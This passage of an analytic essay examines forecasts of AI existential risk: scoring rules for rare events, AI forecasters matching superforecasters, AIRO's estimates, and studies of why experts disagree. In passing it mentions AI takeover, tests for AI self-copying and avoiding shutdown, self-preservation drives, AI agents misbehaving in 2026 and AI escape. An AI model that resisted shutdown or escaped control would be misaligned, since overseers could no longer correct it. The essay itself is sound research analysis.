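Across all participants, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risk by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

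With 169 people, luck alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A strong link between accuracy and either low or high risk estimates should therefore have been visible, unless the accuracy scores were mostly noise. They probably contained a lot of noise, since there were only 38 questions and some overlapped. Noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that comes from skill. If that share were a quarter (the institute's summary gives no figure), a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which a tournament of this size could easily miss.

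The result is therefore compatible with a moderate link in either direction. It also covers accuracy on a mix of subjects, so someone who understood AI very well but knew nothing about hydrogen would have scored as average.

The participants clearly beat the public, so the questions did measure something, and the results don't show that track records are worthless. They do weaken one argument for the low estimates. In 2024, before these scores came out, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted the tournament's estimates should prefer those of the forecasting experts, because past research had found that domain experts perform worse. In this tournament, the domain experts did as well as the forecasting experts overall and better on AI. Someone who therefore gave the two groups equal weight and averaged their medians of 0.38% and 3% would put the chance of extinction through AI by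 2100 at about 1.7%.

The next large batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will look nine times as good as the superforecasters', but if he doesn't, the superforecasters' will look only about 1.09 times as good (0.99 ÷ 0.91). Questions about unlikely events are often lopsided like this, and the problem gets much worse as the probabilities get smaller.

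### Wrong by a factor of 10,000

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and one of them is exactly right. The cost of being wrong is the excess loss, which is how much worse a forecaster scores, on average, than someone who knew the true probability. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q:

Excess Brier loss = (q − p)²

Excess logarithmic loss = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

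| True probability | Forecast | Excess Brier loss | Excess logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1% | One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The Brier loss is about 0.0001 whichever forecaster is right, because it depends only on the distance between the two numbers. Someone who says 60% about a fair coin (last row) loses 100 times as much on the Brier score as someone who is wrong about a rare risk by a factor of 10,000. The logarithmic score handles errors about rare risks better, and it penalises underestimating the risk about eight times as heavily as overestimating it. But it still penalises overestimating the risk by a factor of 10,000 only half as heavily as the mistake about the coin.

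A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions and still be very bad at estimating small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to argue that we can't rely on track records to decide between a forecaster who puts extinction from AI at 1% and one who puts it at one in a million. The first might be slightly better at ordinary questions but greatly overestimate every rare danger.

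### A hundred million forecasts

They support the argument with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities, and F always reports them. G does too, but never gives a probability below 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

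Call G's minimum ε, so ε = 0.01. The two forecasters behave differently only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, that becomes ε² and ε³, or about one in 10,000 and one in a million. Meanwhile each forecaster's score varies a lot from event to event, with a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average over N events is about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out, the error has to be smaller than the advantage:

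Logarithmic score: N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: N ~ 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion

These figures are orders of magnitude that leave out the constants. With the constants included, they are about 2 billion and 2 trillion, so on its own assumptions the argument is, if anything, understated.

The assumptions inflate the number of forecasts needed. Because F and G predict different events, most of the noise comes from one of them getting luckier questions than the other. If they predicted the same events, this luck would cancel out, since their forecasts would be identical 99% of the time. The number needed would then drop to roughly 100,000 under either scoring rule. Of those forecasts, 99% would be unnecessary, because they concern events with probabilities above 1%, on which F and G agree. About 1,000 forecasts of rare events would be enough.

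Choosing between 1% and one in a million is easier still. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. By the same calculation as for the 100 machines, if 1% is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If one in a million is right, the chance that any of them happens is about 0.03%. So if none of the 300 events happens, that would be enough to reject the 1% forecasts at the usual statistical threshold, and if even one happens, that would be very strong evidence against the one-in-a-million forecasts.

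Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That's about right for a forecaster who has mainly forecast elections and interest rates, but wrong for one who has answered a few hundred questions about rare events.

### Does anyone have 300 such events for AI?

Something like this test set already exists for ordinary subjects. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar sites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data, finds that half of those market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Some AI systems have answered about 3,000 market questions whose outcomes are now known, so researchers could check whether those systems exaggerate small probabilities.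 The superforecasters have answered only 57, too few for the same check.

Such a check could show whether someone generally inflates small probabilities, but it couldn't show who is right about AI. Someone could be perfectly calibrated on 300 unlikely coups and bankruptcies and still be wrong about AI if an AI catastrophe isn't unlikely.

We lack a set of rare AI-related events that are independent of one another and close enough in time for forecasts of them to be scored. The best candidate is the smaller AI harms tracked by the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project in which AI systems forecast damage of different sizes. AIRO makes many forecasts, but they overlap. If AI kills fewer than 1,000 people in the next six months, it has also killed fewer than 100,000 and fewer than a billion, so one outcome settles all three forecasts. Repeating the forecasts every week doesn't help much,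 because each six-month period is nearly the same as the one before.

Collecting 300 separate half-years would take 150 years. Counting cyberattacks, epidemics and misbehaving AI systems as three independent trials would cut that to 50 years, but AI will have changed so much by then that the early trials may not be comparable to the later ones. Karger and colleagues had this difficulty in mind, or something very close to it, when they wrote in 2022 that existential risk has "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

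### AI systems catch up with superforecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions, and they have become much better at it. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters still led the best model, GPT-4.5, by a modest margin in an earlier round of ForecastBench. They mentioned a podcast on which Nate Silver guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

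The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, that July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model evaluate their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. AI had already matched the superforecasters in May on questions about data series such as share prices. In July, a system ranked above them for the first time on the market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

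Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had been objecting to such comparisons for months. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024 and that the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps. The organisers also test many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck.

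After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that they normally do better by working in teams and revising as news comes in. The institute accepts the point about the old human scores and planned a new round for the autumn.

More recent contests largely resolve the complaint about stale scores. *Not So Fast* cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had led the bots in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the margin has almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question. They won by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, a statistical tie. Both sides answered the same live questions,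 so the bots couldn't have found the answers online. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

### Reading the price

Good Judgment's other objection, that a model may be copying the market's forecasts rather than making its own, matters more for AI risk. ForecastBench gives participants the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

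Dominus measured how much seeing the price helps. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price, and answering 50% to every question scores 50 on its scale. The models typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and after correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

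The baseline models are weaker than systems that do their own research, so 51.5 understates what the best AI can do alone. But ForecastBench partly measures how well a forecaster uses other people's estimates, and that skill requires good estimates to use. For human extinction, there is no informative market price, only the published estimates that people have been arguing about.

AI systems do seem to pick those up. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle nine-tenths of their answers were between 0% and 70%.

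Kauk thinks models that agree this closely are more likely to be echoing their training data, which includes surveys of experts, than to have found the truth. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Letting them reason for longer barely changed their estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That could be because more capable models recognize more dangers, but they might also have absorbed more of what worried people write.

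### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AIRO goes about it more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the four models that score highest on an index of general AI ability, with no more than one from each family, and uses the median of their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and gives a short rationale with its probabilities. The table compares its forecasts of an AI catastrophe on 10 September 2026 with the median answers that the institute's expert panel gave to a similar question in May and June:

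| AI catastrophe | AIRO | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

(The 6% is the institute's own figure. Harford's "under 5%" may come from a different week, since the forecasts change as the models rerun them.)

The models' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as the experts', so the models aren't just repeating the panel's published answers. Their estimates also differ from one another. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Each model's forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the following six months than the model had predicted.

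Events between now and 2030 will barely test these numbers, because any low forecast will score well if there is no catastrophe. The 12-month forecast of 0.01% is even harder to check. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials), it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, at a constant level of risk, to show that this forecast was too high.

### What parity leaves open

An AI system that matches superforecasters on short-term questions has a track record with the same limits as theirs. New systems join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after they submit forecasts, so much of the evidence for parity comes from questions that close within weeks or months. AIRO's four models don't quite have that record, because the systems that reached parity were mostly specialised. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that general-purpose models were about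 six months behind them in November.

Alexander considers AI forecasters a great success, but he lists kinds of questions on which nobody knows whether they are as accurate. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Forecasts of AI risk are often conditional on how fast AI develops or what governments do. The institute is now testing forecasters on a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed to see what difference it makes.

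Forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, though mathematicians may need several years to formally validate the result. One such event proves little, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen, but it fits the pattern of the 9.7% average from the tournament. The AI forecasters had the same trouble predicting AI progress as the superforecasters, even though they had caught up with them on other subjects.

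People who have been right about AI's abilities may not be right about the other things that determine its risk. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more and more to how AI turns out. If so, a good record of predicting benchmark scores will become a worse guide to the risk.

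For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview.

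His reason is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same one for ignoring an election forecaster who announces that aliens are about to land. It applies equally to AIRO's 12.3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, so anyone who uses it against one estimate has to explain why it doesn't count against the other.

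## How much of the disagreement comes from method?

When Alexander set aside two AI forecasts of a US–China treaty, he was deciding which kind of evidence to trust. According to the method hypothesis, decisions like his produce much of the gap between AI risk estimates. In the strong form of this hypothesis, people reject a probability outright because of how someone arrived at it. In a weaker form, they accept the probability as meaningful but disagree about how much weight to give precedents and arguments. The available studies are fairly strong evidence against the strong form but are largely compatible with the weaker one.

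### Eight weeks of argument

The closest look at the disagreement is the smaller follow-up to the 2022 tournament, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They call it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

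For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

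| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

At least part of the concerned group's drop was a response to the news rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Stubbornness on this scale also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

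The organisers considered four explanations for the deadlock. The first was that people hadn't engaged properly, as Alexander had suggested about the 2022 tournament, where AI was one topic among a dozen. The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against this explanation this time, because everyone spent at least 25 hours on the project and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, Alex Lawsen, a participant, pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

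### What a 5% crux means

Another explanation is that the two groups expect different things from the next few years. Participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and estimated how each possible answer would change their forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

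That sounds feeble, but there is a mathematical reason why such numbers tend to be small. A coherent forecaster's current estimate is already an average of what they would believe after each possible answer. Here is a pair with invented numbers:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 40% | 20% | |
| Risk by 2100 if they do | 31% | 3% | 28 points |
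| Risk by 2100 if they don't | 21% | 0.5% | 20.5 points |
| Risk by 2100, answer unknown | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

If we take the midpoint, 30%, as the chance that testers find the abilities, the expected gap afterwards is:

0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 20.5 = 22.75 points

This is about 5% less than 24, and all of the narrowing comes from the pair's different forecasts of the test result. If both had said 30%, their current estimates would already be 22.75 points apart, and neither would expect the answer to bring them any closer. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a question existed that would greatly reduce the disagreement, people would already disagree less.

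The 5% shows that forecasts for 2030 account for little of the disagreement about 2100. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress, which take up a lot of the public argument, were weak cruxes. But the 5% doesn't mean evidence couldn't move the participants. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told for certain whether the catastrophe happens. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person who lowers their estimate from 25% to 6.2% after learning of an event they had considered 20% likely.

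The search for cruxes also found a difference that does seem to be one of method. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but said they would change their minds if real systems demonstrated the dangers. Consistent with this, superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's effects on society more than experts have since 2025. But people still have to interpret a demonstration. When AI agents misbehaved in 2026, for example, LeCun blamed the people who had designed the agents' containment.

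### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The gap is much smaller over a longer period. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result as thought-provoking. Both groups also thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in almost every economically relevant domain by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

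The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people for a long time, that machines would gain physical abilities more slowly than mental ones, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements are about machines and institutions, and two people with identical views on probability could have all of them.

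Part of the agreement comes from asking about a broader set of outcomes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expects, since an AI takeover could leave the economy booming and many people alive. But a broader outcome doesn't produce agreement by itself. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics said 1% and the concerned group 32%. So most of the agreement comes from the longer period. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which isn't far from their 1%.

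The 30% is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. There is no record of AI ruining civilisations, and nobody will be able to score a thousand-year forecast for a very long time. Sceptics who objected in principle to such numbers could have said so, but the median sceptic gave a very high one. However, people who consider such numbers meaningless, such as Gold and Masrani, are unlikely to volunteer to spend 80 hours producing them.

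### Slow history and extinct mammals

The study's remaining explanation, a difference in worldview, provides the best evidence for the weak form. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that, on most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

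But the mammals are a reference class, just as slow historical change is, so both groups were reasoning from precedent on this point. They disagreed about which precedent AI resembles.

Distrust of long arguments is a clearer difference in method, and we can roughly estimate how much of the disagreement it could explain. As in the earlier example of mixing a base rate with an argument, suppose a sceptic thinks the risk is 20% if the concerned group's reasoning is a good guide and practically zero if it isn't. A sceptic who believes that nine out of ten such arguments fail ends up at 2%. That explains 18 of the 20 percentage points between the two groups, but measured as a ratio, it explains a factor of 10 and leaves a factor of 17. To reach 0.12%, the sceptic would have to give the reasoning only a 0.6% chance of being a good guide, which takes far more distrust than ordinary suspicion of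 long arguments. It would also be odd for someone that distrustful of speculation to give AI a 30% chance of causing disaster within a thousand years.

So distrust of arguments could plausibly explain most of the gap on one scale and less than half of it on the other. This is an illustration, since the study didn't measure how strongly anyone distrusted arguments.

### What podcast guests disagree about

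Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead analysed what people say in public. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, each two or three hours long, from April 2018 to March 2026. They first released the study in 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

They used AI models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises. Then they paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions couldn't both be true. For those pairs, they used the models to find the premises that clashed and identify the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares the root disagreements with the premises the speakers used. If the speakers disagreed equally about everything, the two columns would match.

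| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (X leads to Y) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts, past or present | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones.

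Very few guests openly objected to putting a probability on doom. Koçak and colleagues list 38 lines of argument on the optimistic side. One is that doom claims are unfalsifiable and that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and a known mechanism. Only two speakers contributed to this almost purely frequentist argument, compared with ten for the argument that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

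The study had no category for disputes about method, so its results don't show that method hardly matters. It classed disputes about whether some evidence, estimate or method gave valid grounds for belief as disagreements about values, alongside moral ones, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The models labelled some other disputes about method as factual. One was between Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks that arguments for existential risk have no testable content, and Yudkowsky, who describes a specific way in which an AI could escape. The study's own commentary calls this partly a dispute about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". A third root disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, also labelled factual, is another example of the reference class problem, since they disagree about whether the history of people finding countermeasures to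 new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

A commitment to one method could also influence people's premises before they state them. Someone who trusts precedent will find it obvious that countermeasures will turn up. The study would record the resulting forecast or causal belief, but not why it seemed obvious.

Across all the AI topics in the study, optimists and pessimists used almost the same mix of premises once the topic was held constant. Their shares of facts and of causal claims each differed by about one percentage point. If there were a deep split in how the two sides argue, we might expect the optimists to rely more on facts and the pessimists more on theory, so this is decent evidence against one, at least among people whom Fridman invites. The result depends on the models sorting premises correctly. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted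 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the later step of classifying the disagreements.

### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about their beliefs. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

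The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

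Field thinks a lot of scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. He asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who were more familiar with it tended to be less inclined to think the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

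That correlation is weak, explaining about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the safety researchers may account for most of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else, which seems plausible, these differences between one small group and the rest would alone produce a correlation of about −0.18. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so worry could lead to familiarity with the term rather than the reverse.

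Field ran an experiment that could have tested his explanation. He gave participants one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant effect on their beliefs. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers, and five minutes of reading is a weak test. The adversarial collaboration provides better evidence against Field's explanation. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%.

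None of the nine statements in Field's survey was about how to justify a probability, so the survey doesn't show how many experts object to the method. Some clearly do. Asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one wrote that trends "cannot be used to predict the future", and another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field also sees a resemblance between his clusters and two approaches described by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the engineering approach, people start from problems in existing systems, while in the philosophy approach they think about what very advanced systems would be like in the limit. These approaches differ in method, but Field inferred the resemblance and didn't measure it.

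### Does the conclusion choose the method?

Even if worried people rely more on long theoretical arguments, that reliance may be a side effect of defending their position rather than the reason they hold it. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, suggested this in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post. Sceptics can point out that nobody has ever built AI that surpasses people at everything, no technology has killed everyone, and no supply chain runs entirely without humans. Anyone who expects a break with this record has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation will have several steps.

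This view seems at least partly right. The podcast study similarly found that pessimistic conclusions rested on about half a premise more than neutral ones, after allowing for topic and speaker, while optimistic conclusions showed no clear difference from neutral ones. The view also explains why the concerned group readily used a precedent that suited it, the fate of the large mammals. The sceptics also did plenty of theorising to get from powerful AI before 2100 to human displacement in 2450.

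Which side has the long argument also depends on which outcome is treated as the default. Lawsen's point about the missing summary is relevant here. To the concerned group, survival needs many things to go right, so the sceptics are the ones relying on a chain of steps. On that view, a general distrust of long chains is a reason to worry more.

David Mathers, who had worked on the 2022 tournament, accepted Sanders's explanation but didn't think it excused the concerned group. He said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one had failed to persuade careful people with good forecasting records. Lawsen replied that the organisers had picked these particular superforecasters because they were sceptical, and that several members of the concerned group had forecasting records as good or better. Lawsen's objection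 applies to the sceptics' starting estimates, which are not evidence of who is right because the organisers selected for them. But Mathers also has a point, because the sceptics could have changed their estimates over the eight weeks and didn't.

People can also fail to converge when they use the same method. Under a theorem by Robert Aumann, summarised in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational Bayesians can't go on disagreeing if they have identical priors and their estimates are common knowledge. With different priors, two perfect Bayesians, one who started out expecting slow change and one who didn't, could argue for eight weeks and still end at 0.12% and 20%.

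### Company, temperament and interests

People who find the case for AI risk convincing are more likely to become AI risk specialists, so the fact that most specialists are worried is weaker evidence of risk than it looks. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares this to philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, unlike most philosophers. Selection clearly affects the studies here. The adversarial collaboration found its concerned group through personal recommendation, and most of Field's safety researchers came from a single fellowship, which also funded his survey. Selection can explain why a group gives high estimates, but not why its members found the case convincing.

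People in a group influence each other. For both sides of the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could be conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that if people the participants trust changed their minds, participants would take it as a sign that something important had happened. That is sensible, but it means that each camp's estimates are less independent than they appear, and that a camp could stay wrong for a long time while its members wait for each other.

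The evidence on personality is thinner. The sceptics worked longer hours, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests that they were more conscientious, or possibly less busy. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. A commenter called ramekin added neuroticism, on the theory that some people are predisposed to see the world as dangerous. This theory has some support, because the two sides differed little about the years to 2030 but enormously about 2100. That pattern suggests a stable cause that matters only when there is little concrete evidence to go on. Temperament would fit, but so would a stable difference in method or priors, and the study included no personality test.

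Self-interest could bias risk estimates upward or downward. Mathers observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses very little by admitting that the risk is 2% after all. People who build AI have money and careers at stake, which could bias their estimates downward. In the podcast study, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were about 46% lower for technical staff in industry than for academics, and business leaders were more likely than academics to be optimistic. But those conclusions covered every AI topic, from jobs to companionship, and the differences could reflect inside knowledge as easily as self-interest. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain the 25% estimate from Amodei, who runs an AI company.

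A fairly cheap study could separate method from some of these rival explanations. Researchers could give both camps long theoretical arguments on subjects where neither has a position to defend, and see who finds them convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among its ideas for future research, along with checking whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately. If the concerned group also trusted long arguments about monetary policy or volcanoes, method would look like a real cause of its high estimates. If it trusted them only about AI, that would support a suspicion Mathers raised, that people make an exception for these arguments because they already believe the conclusion.

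## Which kinds of estimate do companies and governments act on?

Officials have to decide what to do about AI while the people who study it still disagree about the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' personal estimates should play no part in those decisions, though they accept that such estimates may help companies and other private decision makers. Unlike someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby, a policymaker who restricts what people can do has to explain the estimate behind the restriction, and has to get that explanation from the forecaster.

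### Who has to justify what?

Narayanan and Kapoor base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a limit on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and users would have to give up some of the benefits of these models because of a danger whose size is a matter of opinion.

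A Bayesian could accept this argument. A judge may feel 90% sure that a defendant is guilty and still acquit, because a hunch doesn't justify sending someone to prison. Similarly, someone could put extinction from AI at 10% and agree that the state can't coerce people on that basis. So a person who rejects P(doom) in policy may not object to it as a probability.

The usual reply, which one reader made in a comment under the essay, is that uncertainty counts against inaction as well as action. Suppose a government turns down a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If it is weighing expected costs, it is acting as though the chance of disaster without the safeguard is below 1 in 5,000, even if no one has stated a number.

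Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government has no estimate and is waiting for a good reason to act. Courts work like this, but they presume innocence because most people think a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. It is less clear that a company releasing a powerful model deserves the same presumption. The people the model might harm haven't agreed to the risk, and they could reasonably reject the belief that the model is safe. The principle protects them too, so it can't by itself justify a government leaving AI alone.

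Another reader imagines a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have the data to estimate the danger, but people would still expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until it understood them better. The government would be reacting to something everyone can see rather than to a forecast. Regulators and AI companies have also mostly settled on observable evidence as their basis for acting.

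### What governments ask for

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the makers of the most advanced models and requires them to always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

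The code's signatories promise to estimate both the probability and the severity of each kind of harm, but they don't have to use numbers. They can give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do. They may also include risk estimates, but a company can follow the code without anybody stating a probability of catastrophe. A strict frequentist would have little trouble with the tiers, because how often a model completes a dangerous task in testing is an ordinary frequency. The frequentist would start to object when someone infers from the test result how likely real harm is.

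The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of some 30 countries, gives no probability of its own for loss of control in its February 2026 edition. It says that experts disagree widely about the likelihood, and it concentrates on the conditions required for people to lose control, such as AI systems having the necessary abilities and being inclined to use them. Researchers can study each of these conditions now.

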